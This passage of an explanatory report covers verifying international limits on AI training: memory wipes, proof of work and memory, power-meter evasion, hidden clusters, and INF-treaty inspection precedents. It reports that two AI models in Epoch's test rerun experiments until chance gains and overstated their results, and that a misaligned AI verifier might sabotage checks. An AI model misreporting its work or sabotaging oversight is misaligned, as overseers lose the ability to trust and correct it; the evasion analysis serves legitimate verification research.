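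A cheat could try to move a secret model to another device during the wipe and back afterwards. The verifier therefore has to wipe all connected devices at the same time or disconnect them from each other. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

Timing might reveal when a rack has fetched filler from its neighbour. According to Cankaya, a server reads its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. A measuring device right next to the server could in principle detect the difference, though Cankaya knows of no demonstration. Amodo's 1-millisecond deadline is hundreds of times too long to tell the two apart.

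*Notes on software based compute usage verification*, a research note from December 2025, suggests asking a chip questions that test its whole memory at once. Each answer is a single bit that depends on all the stored filler, so the chip has to read all of it to answer. An H100 can read its own memory in roughly 30 milliseconds. A disk could supply only about 0.3 gigabytes in that time, so a cheat could not keep much of the filler there, though across 100 chips this would still free 30 gigabytes of memory. The note describes itself as unpolished, and nobody had tried the method on an H100 when it was published. It also proposes a simpler alternative, which is to put the chips in a data centre in Greenland and have an American and a Chinese technician set up each one together.

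### Proof of work and proof of memory

Wipes limit what data a rack can retain, but it could still do secret work between wipes. The essay's other proposal is to check that the declared work uses nearly all of the rack's computation ("proof of work") or memory ("proof of memory").

For proof of work, the verifier reruns a sample of the declared jobs, measures how much chip time they take, and scales this up to all the jobs. Suppose a rack of 100 chips runs for a day, or 2,400 chip-hours. The verifier reruns one job in 1,000, and the sample takes 2.1 chip-hours. All the declared jobs should then have taken about 2,100 chip-hours, which leaves about 300, or 12.5 per cent, unexplained.

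The missing hours might be secret work, or the chips might have been idle because customers were asleep. An honest operator would need to show that idle chips were idle. It could switch some racks off in quiet periods, or give them puzzles to solve. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tested puzzles of this kind. The verifier sends a chip a problem that takes a known amount of calculation and times the answer. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer comes late. Some puzzles use the circuits that AI models rely on for multiplying matrices, and others test whether data is in the chip's own memory. Monfared and colleagues regard the results as rough indicators of use, not proof. The puzzles also use a lot of power.

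Scher and Thiergart describe a broader version, which they call compute accounting. The operator can combine several kinds of evidence, as long as the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. For example, reruns might account for 70 per cent of a data centre's chip-hours, and inspectors might have seen another 15 per cent switched off. Another 12 per cent might come from racks whose connections are capped too low for a large training run. That would leave 3 per cent unexplained. But the capped racks could still generate rollouts, so this argument is weaker for ruling out reinforcement learning.

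For proof of memory, the verifier adds up the space taken by the approved model and by the working data for customers' conversations, and has the prover fill the rest with filler data. It then queries random locations, as in a wipe, while the rack keeps working. A secret model would need space for its own weights and for every rollout in progress, so a rack with little free memory could run only a few rollouts at a time. Training would need even more space. This is difficult because the working data changes constantly. According to Cankaya, finding a protocol that could handle these changes without disrupting normal operation is an open problem.

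### Why a rack's capacity is hard to measure

A rack has a fixed amount of memory, but the amount of arithmetic it can do depends on the task. An Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, can perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit ones. If declared 16-bit work takes up half of the chip's time, it can do as many 8-bit operations in the other half as it could have done 16-bit operations in the whole period.

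A chip can also be busy without doing much arithmetic. To write one token for one customer, an H100 running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights has to read 70 gigabytes from memory, which takes about 22 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 0.14 milliseconds. Operators therefore serve many customers at once, but even with 50, the arithmetic circuits would be busy only a third of the time. A secret job that needed a lot of arithmetic and little memory traffic might run during the idle time.

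A power meter seems like a way around this, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a meter could miss. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the voltage and even the numbers being multiplied, all of which the prover controls. A cheat can therefore run the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the saved energy on hidden work. Ignoring uncertainty about fans and other overheads, the saved energy allows this much hidden work, as a share of the machine's capacity:

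*h* × (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ) / *r*ₛ

Here *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, *r*ₘₐₓ and *r*ₘᵢₙ are the most and least energy that a declared operation could plausibly take, and *r*ₛ is the least that a secret operation could take. Suppose the declared work uses half the capacity, each declared operation takes between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, and a secret operation takes 0.5. The prover could then hide work equal to 40 per cent of the machine's capacity. The secret work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

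Measurements from A100s gave a worst case of 116 per cent, meaning the meter could miss more hidden work than the machine's entire capacity for declared work. This upper limit combines worst-case assumptions that may not all be possible at once, but Kimpson and colleagues also found a schedule that hid at least 41 per cent. They reduced the limit to 5.9 per cent by further restricting the prover and letting the verifier rerun the declared work under observed conditions. Even that figure assumes that the meter is perfect and that another check has confirmed the declared work ran.

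### Three thresholds

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* examines how strict these measures have to be to stop a developer who generates rollouts on monitored racks and trains on them at a hidden site. The developer needs spare chips, up-to-date weights on those chips and a way to get the rollouts out. Blocking any one of these would probably make training impractical with current algorithms.

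| What the developer needs | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chips to generate rollouts | Proof of work or proof of memory | More than 95% of computation accounted for |
| Up-to-date weights on those chips | Memory wipes | Every few minutes |
| A way to get the rollouts out | Recomputation | Less than 0.01% of output can carry hidden data |

The first threshold follows from the essay's assumption that 5 per cent of a country's compute is hidden. A developer with that much hidden compute would at most double its capacity by also using 5 per cent of the monitored chips. The threshold should therefore depend on how many chips are hidden. If only 0.1 per cent were hidden, 5 per cent of the monitored chips would provide about 50 times as much compute as the hidden ones, and the verifier would have to account for far more than 95 per cent.

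The interval between wipes assumes that data transfer is capped at 100 kilobytes a second. A 3-gigabyte refresh would take eight hours to arrive at that rate, so wiping every few minutes leaves a wide margin. A developer would have to split a 100-gigabyte model into about 20,000 independent parts of 5 megabytes each to get around wipes every minute. The author knows of no work that has done this without a large loss of performance, and is not sure it is possible.

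The leakage threshold depends on how selective a developer can be with rollouts. Many rollouts teach a model little, so a developer can discard most of them and train on the best. In one experiment the essay cites, performance began to suffer when the developer kept only one rollout in 16. A leakage of 0.01 per cent would let out one in 10,000, a far harsher selection than the author has seen in any published method. The essay puts the leakage of existing prototypes at 1 per cent and argues that a developer could tolerate it. This may be too pessimistic, since one in 100 is already well below the one in 16 at which performance began to suffer.

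The amount of traffic also matters. If a rack sends 100 kilobytes a second and 0.01 per cent of that traffic can carry hidden data, a rollout of 50,000 tokens takes almost three hours to leak out. If the rack sends 10 megabytes a second, it takes less than two minutes. A looser cap on traffic can therefore undo much of the benefit of accurate recomputation.

The author guesses that any one of these thresholds would delay developers by at least a year, the time they would need to find algorithms that got around it. This estimate does not apply if AI is already speeding up the research.

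None of the tests described so far has met any threshold on a working rack. Kimpson and colleagues' figure of 5.9 per cent comes closest to the first threshold, but it applies to one type of chip under favourable conditions. Amodo's 43-minute wipe is many times too slow. For leakage, exact reruns look more promising than statistical ones.

The essay originally left open whether the three measures were feasible on short notice. In a later edit, the author considers it feasible to develop them and expects somebody to build prototypes of some within a few months. The author describes proof of memory and recomputation there as "probably workable" but does not mention wipes or proof of work. Cankaya's June 2026 paper refers to other researchers' then-unpublished work on accounting for computation and memory.

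## Whether the checks would hold during an intelligence explosion

The case for brute-force checks rests on four premises:

1. Dangerous progress in AI requires a lot of compute.
2. Verifiers can monitor most of that compute.
3. Verifiers can tell training apart from permitted use.
4. Verifiers discover a violation early enough for the other side to respond.

All four premises are plausible, with some reservations, while people still direct most AI research. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would take over that work and might do it much faster, which would make each one less plausible.

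### How better algorithms help a cheat

Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given result requires. If the requirement halves every *h* months, then after *t* months a cluster can do the work that originally took a cluster this many times larger:

2^(*t*/*h*)

If the requirement halves every six months, it will fall by a factor of 16 in two years. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could then do what 160,000 can do today.

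Nobody knows the halving time precisely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated about eight months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. That is a very wide range for anyone drafting a treaty:

| Required compute halves every | Gain in one year | Gain in two years | What 10,000 hidden H100s can do after two years |
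|---|---|---|---|
| 22 months | 1.5 times | 2 times | The work of 21,000 today |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | The work of 80,000 |
| 6 months | 4 times | 16 times | The work of 160,000 |
| 2 months | 64 times | 4,096 times | The work of 41 million |

An intelligence explosion might look more like the last row, where the hidden cluster ends up with more than ten times the capacity Google had in late 2025. Limits on training runs weaken at the same rate. With a six-month halving time, the signatories of the MIRI draft treaty would have to lower its cap from 10²⁴ operations to about 6 × 10²² within two years to keep it equally strict.

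The cheat may be able to copy some of the better algorithms it needs. Better data is particularly easy to copy, because a good dataset of 15 trillion tokens takes up only about 30 terabytes, which fits on two or three large hard disks. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times more efficient in six years, so the compute needed halved every 13 months. The runs used no more than 10¹⁹ operations, which is tiny, so the figures may not apply to large models.

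A very small cluster benefits less. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times more efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times more efficient. Eight H100s could finish the smaller run in about nine hours but would need a century for the larger one. A cluster of 10,000 could finish the larger run in a month, so this effect gives little protection against a state that has hidden thousands of chips.

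The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having developed it for much less than comparable American models cost. Senior officials from two American administrations said the model surprised them, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). The article recommends that governments track new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data as closely as they track chips. This is sensible advice for intelligence agencies, but it would be hard to apply in treaty inspections because inspectors have no reliable way to count algorithms.

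### The pace of research in 2026

Two pieces of evidence from late 2026 bear on how close an intelligence explosion might be, and they seem to conflict.

The more alarming one comes from OpenAI's records. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the perplexity of the company's base models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, analyses these figures. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's internal code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

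For a verifier, the cause of an acceleration in AI research matters more than its speed. If OpenAI sped up only by using more chips, a rival could see most of the expansion, but if its algorithms improved, a small hidden cluster might be able to make the same progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks compute efficiency is a very large part of the recent acceleration.

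The jump may have a less dramatic explanation. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The jump could therefore reflect two years of ordinary human research reaching a product all at once, followed by several increases in scale that the company had put off. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but thinks METR should have included it as the default explanation. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test sample was small. The steep part of the curve also covers less than a year, and broader indexes of ability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a later hypothesis from METR, that models differ in how much they gain from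 writing longer answers.

The more reassuring evidence comes from a direct test of whether AI can invent training methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to find a new way to improve an already trained model. Epoch compared the results with a recent method, invented by people and not seen by either model, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

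Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much its own method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and both overstated the originality and success of their work in their reports. Newer models still did not match the human method, although they had probably read about it during training. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, and notes that most tests of AI agents' research ability use narrow tasks whose success is easy to check.

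These findings are compatible, because METR measured the output of a whole company and Epoch measured AI working alone. AI could speed up human researchers considerably before it can replace them. One of METR's *Notes* argues that Anthropic's researchers are probably more than twice as productive with coding agents as without them, based on an eightfold rise in the code they merge each day. AI working alone has also done better elsewhere. IFP, an American think tank, reports that Anthropic's models achieved a 97 per cent improvement on an open problem in AI safety in a week or less, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers.

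Epoch's test is therefore weak evidence about 2027. Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress exceptionally fast. The test's small size should also worry verifiers. Eight chips can supply 3,000 chip-hours in 16 days, so if a later model succeeds at this kind of task, a secret laboratory could run the experiments on a cluster too small to require registration under any limit yet proposed.

Pachocki suggests that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity. Such a limit would not weaken as algorithms improved, because it applies to the finished model and not to the compute used to train it. But a developer could make a strong model look weak. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be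 extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch crude tricks like this by reading the training code and data, but subtler ones might be hard even to define. The limit would also do nothing about undeclared projects.

### Hidden clusters that draw less power

As the compute required for a violation falls, verifiers have to monitor smaller clusters. A training run that uses 100,000 H100s today draws 140 megawatts. If the compute it requires halves every six months, in two years it will need only 6,250 of those chips, drawing about 9 megawatts. Each year's new chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the previous year's, so a cheat who managed to divert new ones would need only 3.4 megawatts.

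Scher and Thiergart were already worried about clusters of 5,000 H100s in 2024, because a state might link twenty such clusters for one large training run. Each cluster would use about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. At the time the world had around 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, and most data centre power went to computing other than AI. Even if splitting the run across twenty sites cost 30 per cent more, they think a government that wanted to cheat could easily pay. They think verifiers will probably have to monitor much more compute over time.

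Automated research would also make each hidden chip more valuable, because the chip could run AI researchers as well as train models. Suppose a chip generates 2,000 tokens a second and each AI researcher needs 50 tokens a second. One chip could run 40 researchers, and 5,000 chips could run 200,000, far more than the few hundred trustworthy people a secret project might struggle to recruit.

It is unclear how much these researchers would achieve, since their experiments would have to share the same 5,000 chips. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, ask how much a million AI researchers, each better than the best human, would speed up progress. They argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that new experiments are the best way to improve it. If compute for experiments is the main constraint, a hidden cluster will remain far behind the open projects,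 and counting chips will still be useful.

Scher and Thiergart also say that superintelligent AI might find new ways to make advanced chips outside the few factories that inspectors watch. This seems a more distant problem, because somebody would still have to build a new factory.

### When training looks like permitted use

Most of the technical checks work because training currently moves far more data between racks than inference does. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, nothing guarantees that this will continue. A weight update can be a million times larger than the text the racks calculate it from, but it adds little information because the text and the program determine it. In principle, racks might therefore be able to share what they learn in messages about as small as ordinary text. The essay compares this with tripping over a shoelace, where a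 video of the accident would be a large file but the lesson fits in a short sentence.

Current methods compress updates by a factor of about 100, far short of a millionfold reduction. Reuter and colleagues, whose compartmentalization proposal relies on a similar gap, think developers cannot close it. Nobody has demonstrated extreme compression in a frontier training run or proved it impossible. This open question matters much more in an intelligence explosion, because thousands of AI systems doing research could look for such a method at once.

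A developer might also make progress without any large training run. In the essay's example, each rack trains a model about the size of GPT-3 every few hours and sends out only the results of the experiment. Training the original GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would occupy a rack of 100 H100s for three months. If the compute needed to match its ability has halved every eight months since then, a rack could now do so in two or three hours.

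Limits on communication would hardly affect experiments on small models. Even under the strictest cap considered earlier, which leaves only 0.01 per cent of the traffic able to carry hidden data, a rack could leak 10 bytes a second, enough to send out 1,000 test scores in about seven minutes. Wiping the memory every few minutes would interrupt the experiments, and accounting for nearly all of the chips' work would reveal them. A verifier who expects this kind of research would therefore want one of those two measures as well as recomputation.

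### Progress without retraining

A ban on training does not cover all progress, because a developer can improve a finished model's results without changing its weights. The developer can let the model reason for longer, attempt a problem many times, use better tools or work in a team with copies of itself.

It is hard to tell how much of recent progress came from running models for longer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of ability began to rise faster around the time that reasoning models appeared. The fourth, which allowed each model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, but developers also began using much more reinforcement learning at about the same time, and the data do not separate the two causes.

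Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so an agreement could ban it. But it produces large gains without a better base model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall capability. Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for further reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also points out that pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Checks that reliably stopped only pretraining could therefore leave a path to an intelligence explosion open.

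An agreement that let permitted models do AI research would also build up what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang, meaning better algorithms that developers have found but are not yet allowed to use. A rival could steal them, or their owner could use them on the day the agreement ended. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every six months, the same chips could do 16 times as much after a two-year pause, and most of the progress that the pause had prevented might arrive within months. Larsen and colleagues still consider a temporary slowdown worthwhile if the benefit of the extra time outweighs the harm from faster progress afterwards. They would prefer to limit algorithmic research too, but that is harder to check.

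### Detection and response times

Three delays separate a violation from the other side's response: finding evidence, agreeing on what it means and acting on it. If inspectors need three months to notice a hidden project, governments argue for six months, and the injured state needs another three to restart its own work, the total delay is one year.

Plan A calculated that a small secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The table shows what happens to a ten-year project if AI speeds up its research but the other side still takes a year to respond.

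| Speed of the secret research | Time the project needs | Position of the other side |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 10 years | Responds with 9 years to spare |
| 5 times faster | 2 years | Responds with 1 year to spare |
| 10 times faster | 1 year | Has no time to spare |
| 50 times faster | 10 weeks | Responds almost 10 months too late |

IFP considers a scenario in which AI abilities jump every week, or even every day, by as much as they did with Anthropic's Mythos model, which was much better at cyberattacks than its predecessors. A register of chips that states update every 90 days would then always be badly out of date.

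Verifiers can shorten some of the delays. Cameras, power meters and network taps can report immediately, while visits and interviews take weeks. Arguments between governments usually cause the longest delay, and a treaty could avoid them by fixing the response in advance. For instance, it could require a data centre to switch off within an hour of an alarm and stay off until both sides were satisfied. Governments would only accept this if false alarms were very rare, and an automatic shutdown wouldn't work at a site that nobody knows about.

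Fear of acting too late could also push governments to attack on poor evidence. The AI Frontiers article criticises "mutual assured AI malfunction", a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. This requires each state to know how far its rivals have got. If a breakthrough might take only days, a government might not wait for good evidence before attacking, and its rival, knowing this, might attack first. In the article's example, American officials see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. Treaty inspections should produce better evidence than spying, but governments would feel the same pressure to act before they were sure.

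### AI as attacker and as helper

The designs in earlier sections assume that the people trying to defeat the checks are human experts, perhaps with some help from AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a security study that describes today's most capable attackers as operations of about 1,000 people working for years with budgets of up to $1 billion. Few states can mount such an operation. Scher and Thiergart suggest that once AI systems are as good as human experts, a state might use 100,000 of these systems in a top-priority operation.

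AI systems developed during an intelligence explosion could search for flaws in a network tap, design a transmitter that the sensors can't detect, or write convincing false records. Scher and Thiergart warn that even cryptography, which people now trust, might fail against much more advanced technology. Flaws in hardware are especially hard to fix, because engineers may need years to replace a chip in every data centre but can correct software within days.

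Crude checks give an attacker far fewer opportunities than a verification server, which has complicated hardware and software. An attacker cannot hack a cable that technicians have removed, or start a rack that has no power supply. But people and cameras must still confirm that the crude measures remain in place, and a capable AI system might be able to fool both.

AI can also help the verifier. Besides reading records, it could test new monitoring devices by attacking them before inspectors install them, and help evaluators find abilities that a model is hiding. The verifier would usually have more chips than the violator. If 1 per cent of compute is hidden, the monitored chips could run 99 times as many copies of a similar model as the hidden chips could.

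But the two sides might not have similar models. A state that obeys the agreement holds its models at the permitted level while a secret project keeps improving its own, and many weaker systems might not be able to catch a few stronger ones. The verifier also has to trust its AI. Scher and Thiergart note that a misaligned system, meaning one whose goals differ from its developers', might sabotage the checks it was supposed to run. The exaggerated reports in Epoch's test were a milder version of this problem, and they meant that people had to check every result themselves. An inspection system that needed as much human checking would be too slow to help much in an intelligence explosion.

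Scher and Thiergart conclude that it is probably futile to design checks now that would withstand superintelligent AI. Verifiers would need new methods by then, and might have to develop them with AI's help. Checks possible today could at most delay the arrival of superintelligent AI and give people time to prepare for it.

### Starting before or after research is automated

The checks are much more promising if they start before AI can do most AI research. A secret project would then begin with models that still need human scientists, who might reveal it. Its algorithms would improve at roughly the historical rate, so a verifier could estimate how fast the limits were losing their effect and tighten them. The checks would also delay the automation of AI research by making it harder to train models that are better at it.

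If the checks start only after AI can automate research, a cheat could copy an automated researcher to its hidden site before inspectors arrive, since a model with a trillion weights fits on a single disk. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says "all bets are off" in this case. The essay suggests that limits on communication between chips would not necessarily slow research once AI can quickly invent new algorithms, though they might if learning turns out to need constant communication whatever the algorithm.

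IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will fully automate their research by 2028, while a simple METR forecast puts 99 per cent automation at around 2032. The brute-force checks would take about a year to prepare, so they would be ready in January 2028 if work began in January 2027. Chips with built-in security features would arrive in 2029 at the earliest. If the company leaders are right, the brute-force checks would be barely ready in time and the secure chips would be too late, but on METR's forecast both could be in place before automation.

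Governments may not agree to anything until the danger is obvious, which could well be after AI research has been automated. IFP therefore proposes building the equipment before anyone has decided to use it. It wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium with industry that would develop prototypes and build a fully verifiable data centre. It also proposes that American officials use the dialogue with China to prepare joint checks, and that governments agree in advance on the level of automated research that would trigger a response.

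If an intelligence explosion had already begun and no verification equipment was ready, the safest first step would be to switch data centres off, because no new algorithm can make a site look switched off while its chips are working. The two governments could then restart known sites one at a time as the checks became available, but they would still have to look for hidden sites.

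## What the checks reveal, and whether rivals would accept them

The checks would work best if they started before AI could do most AI research. Two rivals would then have to let each other's inspectors and devices into some of their most valuable buildings before either felt desperate. Access that proves compliance can also expose secrets, weaknesses and targets, which political scientists call the transparency-security trade-off.

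### Why states refuse inspections

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often refuse to let a rival inspect them because the rival would see more than whether they were complying. They find the usual explanation for the rarity of arms control, that states fear cheating, incomplete because a state could end its rival's fear by allowing inspection.

In their model, a deal must meet two requirements. The chance of detection must be high enough to make cheating unattractive, and the inspecting state must not learn so much that it would do better to break the deal and use its new military advantage. If the access needed to meet the first requirement violates the second, no deal is possible.

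The first requirement can be written as a formula. Leaving out the model's discount for future gains, a state complies if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds before the next check, and τ is the chance that the check detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the two sides' combined gain from the deal, which is the most a cheat could lose. *G* is the gain from successful cheating, and *k* is the cost of trying.

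If λ is 10 per cent, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1, the state complies when τ, the chance of detection at each check, is at least 44 per cent. If *G* is 120, the right side comes to 11 while the left can't exceed 10, so the state won't comply even if detection is certain. A government that expects superintelligence to bring decisive military advantage may see its choice this way. More frequent checks would help. If checking twice as often halves both λ and *k*, a 53 per cent chance of detection at each check is enough, even with *G* at 120.

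The model favours verifiers because it assumes no false alarms. It also ignores the cost of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman regard as negligible compared with the cost of arming. That is reasonable for a few hundred inspectors, but not for a year of idle data centres. Brute-force checks mostly reduce what a state has to reveal, at a higher financial cost.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several historical cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. In their account, it did so because it believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. The remaining doubts about Iraq's weapons contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most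 successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which spies could count.

### Why data centres are a hard case

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, examined 24 military technologies that also have civilian uses. They asked how hard it is to tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors must look. They also asked how widely armed forces and industry use each technology, which determines how much inspectors will see beyond what they need to check.

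| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: good prospects for agreement | Warships: limits that each side checks with its own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear materials: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyberweapons, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, which failed three times between 1978 and 1989, show what goes wrong in the last group. Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. Inspections might have settled such arguments, but American officials thought inspectors would learn too much about other satellites.

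AI chips seem to belong in the same group. Daley (2026) is slightly more hopeful in *Proving the Negative*, because a large training cluster is at least easy to see. But a monitor who checked the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its compute, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

A technology can become easier to control over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles. Space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and the Soviet Union rejected the inspections needed to tell the two apart. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos while space rockets still launched from open pads, and the United States no longer asked for inspections.

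Brute-force measures deliberately make this kind of change. If a data centre must be off, any running chip is a violation. If its racks have no fast connections, inspectors need to know much less about what its chips are computing. Governments could also move military computing out of the buildings that foreign inspectors visit, though the chips used for it would still need some separate check.

### What each measure gives away

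The table shows what a rival could learn from each measure and what the measure would cost the inspected state. The cost estimates come from earlier sections.

| Measure | What a rival could learn | Main cost to the inspected state |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and site visits | How much compute the state has and where it is, which would help in planning an attack | Foreign visitors at sensitive sites |
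| Surveillance of people and laboratories | Who the key experts are, and what they are working on | Lost privacy and disrupted research |
| Shutdown | Very little beyond the chip count | About $270 billion for a year, counting only the four largest American builders and their users |
| Bandwidth caps | The position of a switch, or how busy each rack is | No ordinary large-scale training, and little or no video |
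| Recomputation | Traffic patterns; if the protections fail, user data, model designs and weights | Under 1% of the price of the chips for taps and storage; perhaps 5% of performance for exact reruns |
| Memory wipes | The size and speed of a rack's memory | About 15% of a rack's time, for a 43-minute wipe after every four hours of work |
| Accounting for work | How many chips are busy, and how efficiently they run | Idle chips must be off or solving puzzles |

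Shutdowns and bandwidth caps reveal little because their readings are simple. An inspector who checks a bandwidth switch every day learns only whether it is still in the slow position. Recomputation lets the chips do much more useful work, but its devices handle the traffic itself, so they could reveal more. Hashes hide the content, but the number of hashes would still show how busy a rack was unless the gateway released packets at a constant rate.

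Even routine readings may become informative in bulk. Daley warns that a series of compliance reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images, hiring data and publications. The rival might also use future AI systems to infer more from the records it keeps, which is a good reason to limit how long either side may store them.

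Two governments could use different measures at different sites. They could recompute samples of the workloads at commercial sites, where the main secrets belong to companies, and keep the most sensitive military sites switched off. A state with many such military sites would lose a lot by keeping them off, so its generals would presumably argue for exemptions.

Until zero-knowledge proofs need far less computation, a state that wants to reveal almost nothing has to give up some use of its chips. Some people hope that cryptography will remove most of this trade-off. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, has published an argument for this, and *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar one.

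### Thirty inspectors outside a missile factory

The best precedent for permanent monitoring by a rival is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Before it, neither superpower had agreed to 24-hour inspection of its arms factories, as Joseph Harahan's official history notes in *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The two superpowers had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty by May 1991, according to the U.S. Department of State's introduction to the *INF Treaty* (1987).

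The hardest site was a factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. It had assembled the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The first stages looked alike, and the two missiles travelled in similar canisters and railway wagons. But the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so the Americans needed to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister.

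*INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the same history, explains the solution. Up to 30 American inspectors could live beside the factory, watch its gates day and night, and patrol the perimeter, but they could not go in. They measured any departing wagon large enough to hold a banned missile, and could x-ray it with a scanner called CargoScan. Eight times a year they could also choose a missile and look inside its canister. If the factory had shipped 80 missiles in a year, including five disguised SS-20s, eight random openings would have had a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one SS-20, even without the x-rays.

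Soviet inspectors had similar rights at Magna in Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. Between 400 and 500 vehicles a week passed through the fence. The inspectors, accompanied by American escorts, could watch every vehicle that left but could inspect only those with cargo as large as a Pershing's first stage.

The arrangement hid nearly everything the two sides wanted to hide. The Americans learned the outer size of the SS-25, a few internal measurements and roughly how many left the factory, but they did not see how workers built it. Reciprocity also discouraged excessive demands, because whatever the Americans asked for at Votkinsk affected what the Soviets could ask for at Magna.

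Even so, CargoScan caused a crisis. In February 1990 Soviet officials objected to some of its operating procedures, including the storage of its magnetic tapes. When a wagon carrying a missile left the factory on 1 March, they refused to let the Americans scan it. The two sides held the wagon in a building under American observation for eight days. The Soviets then opened the canister but moved the wagon out unscanned, and two more wagons left without a scan. The US Secretary of State, James Baker, protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both capitals spent five days at the factory and agreed on new procedures, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under The INF Treaty*.

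The dispute over the tapes would probably recur with AI, because a prover can worry as much about a device's records as about its sensors. In the United States, Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty had used earlier delays with CargoScan to argue that nobody could verify peace, according to The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*.

### Where the likeness to AI fails

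A network tap is a bit like the gate at Votkinsk, and recomputing a randomly chosen answer is a bit like opening a canister. But a banned missile was harmless until it left the factory, whereas a data centre can break a ban on training, or help to design a weapon, while sending out hardly any data. The difference of 20 centimetres stayed the same, but the difference in traffic between training and inference may shrink as developers improve their methods.

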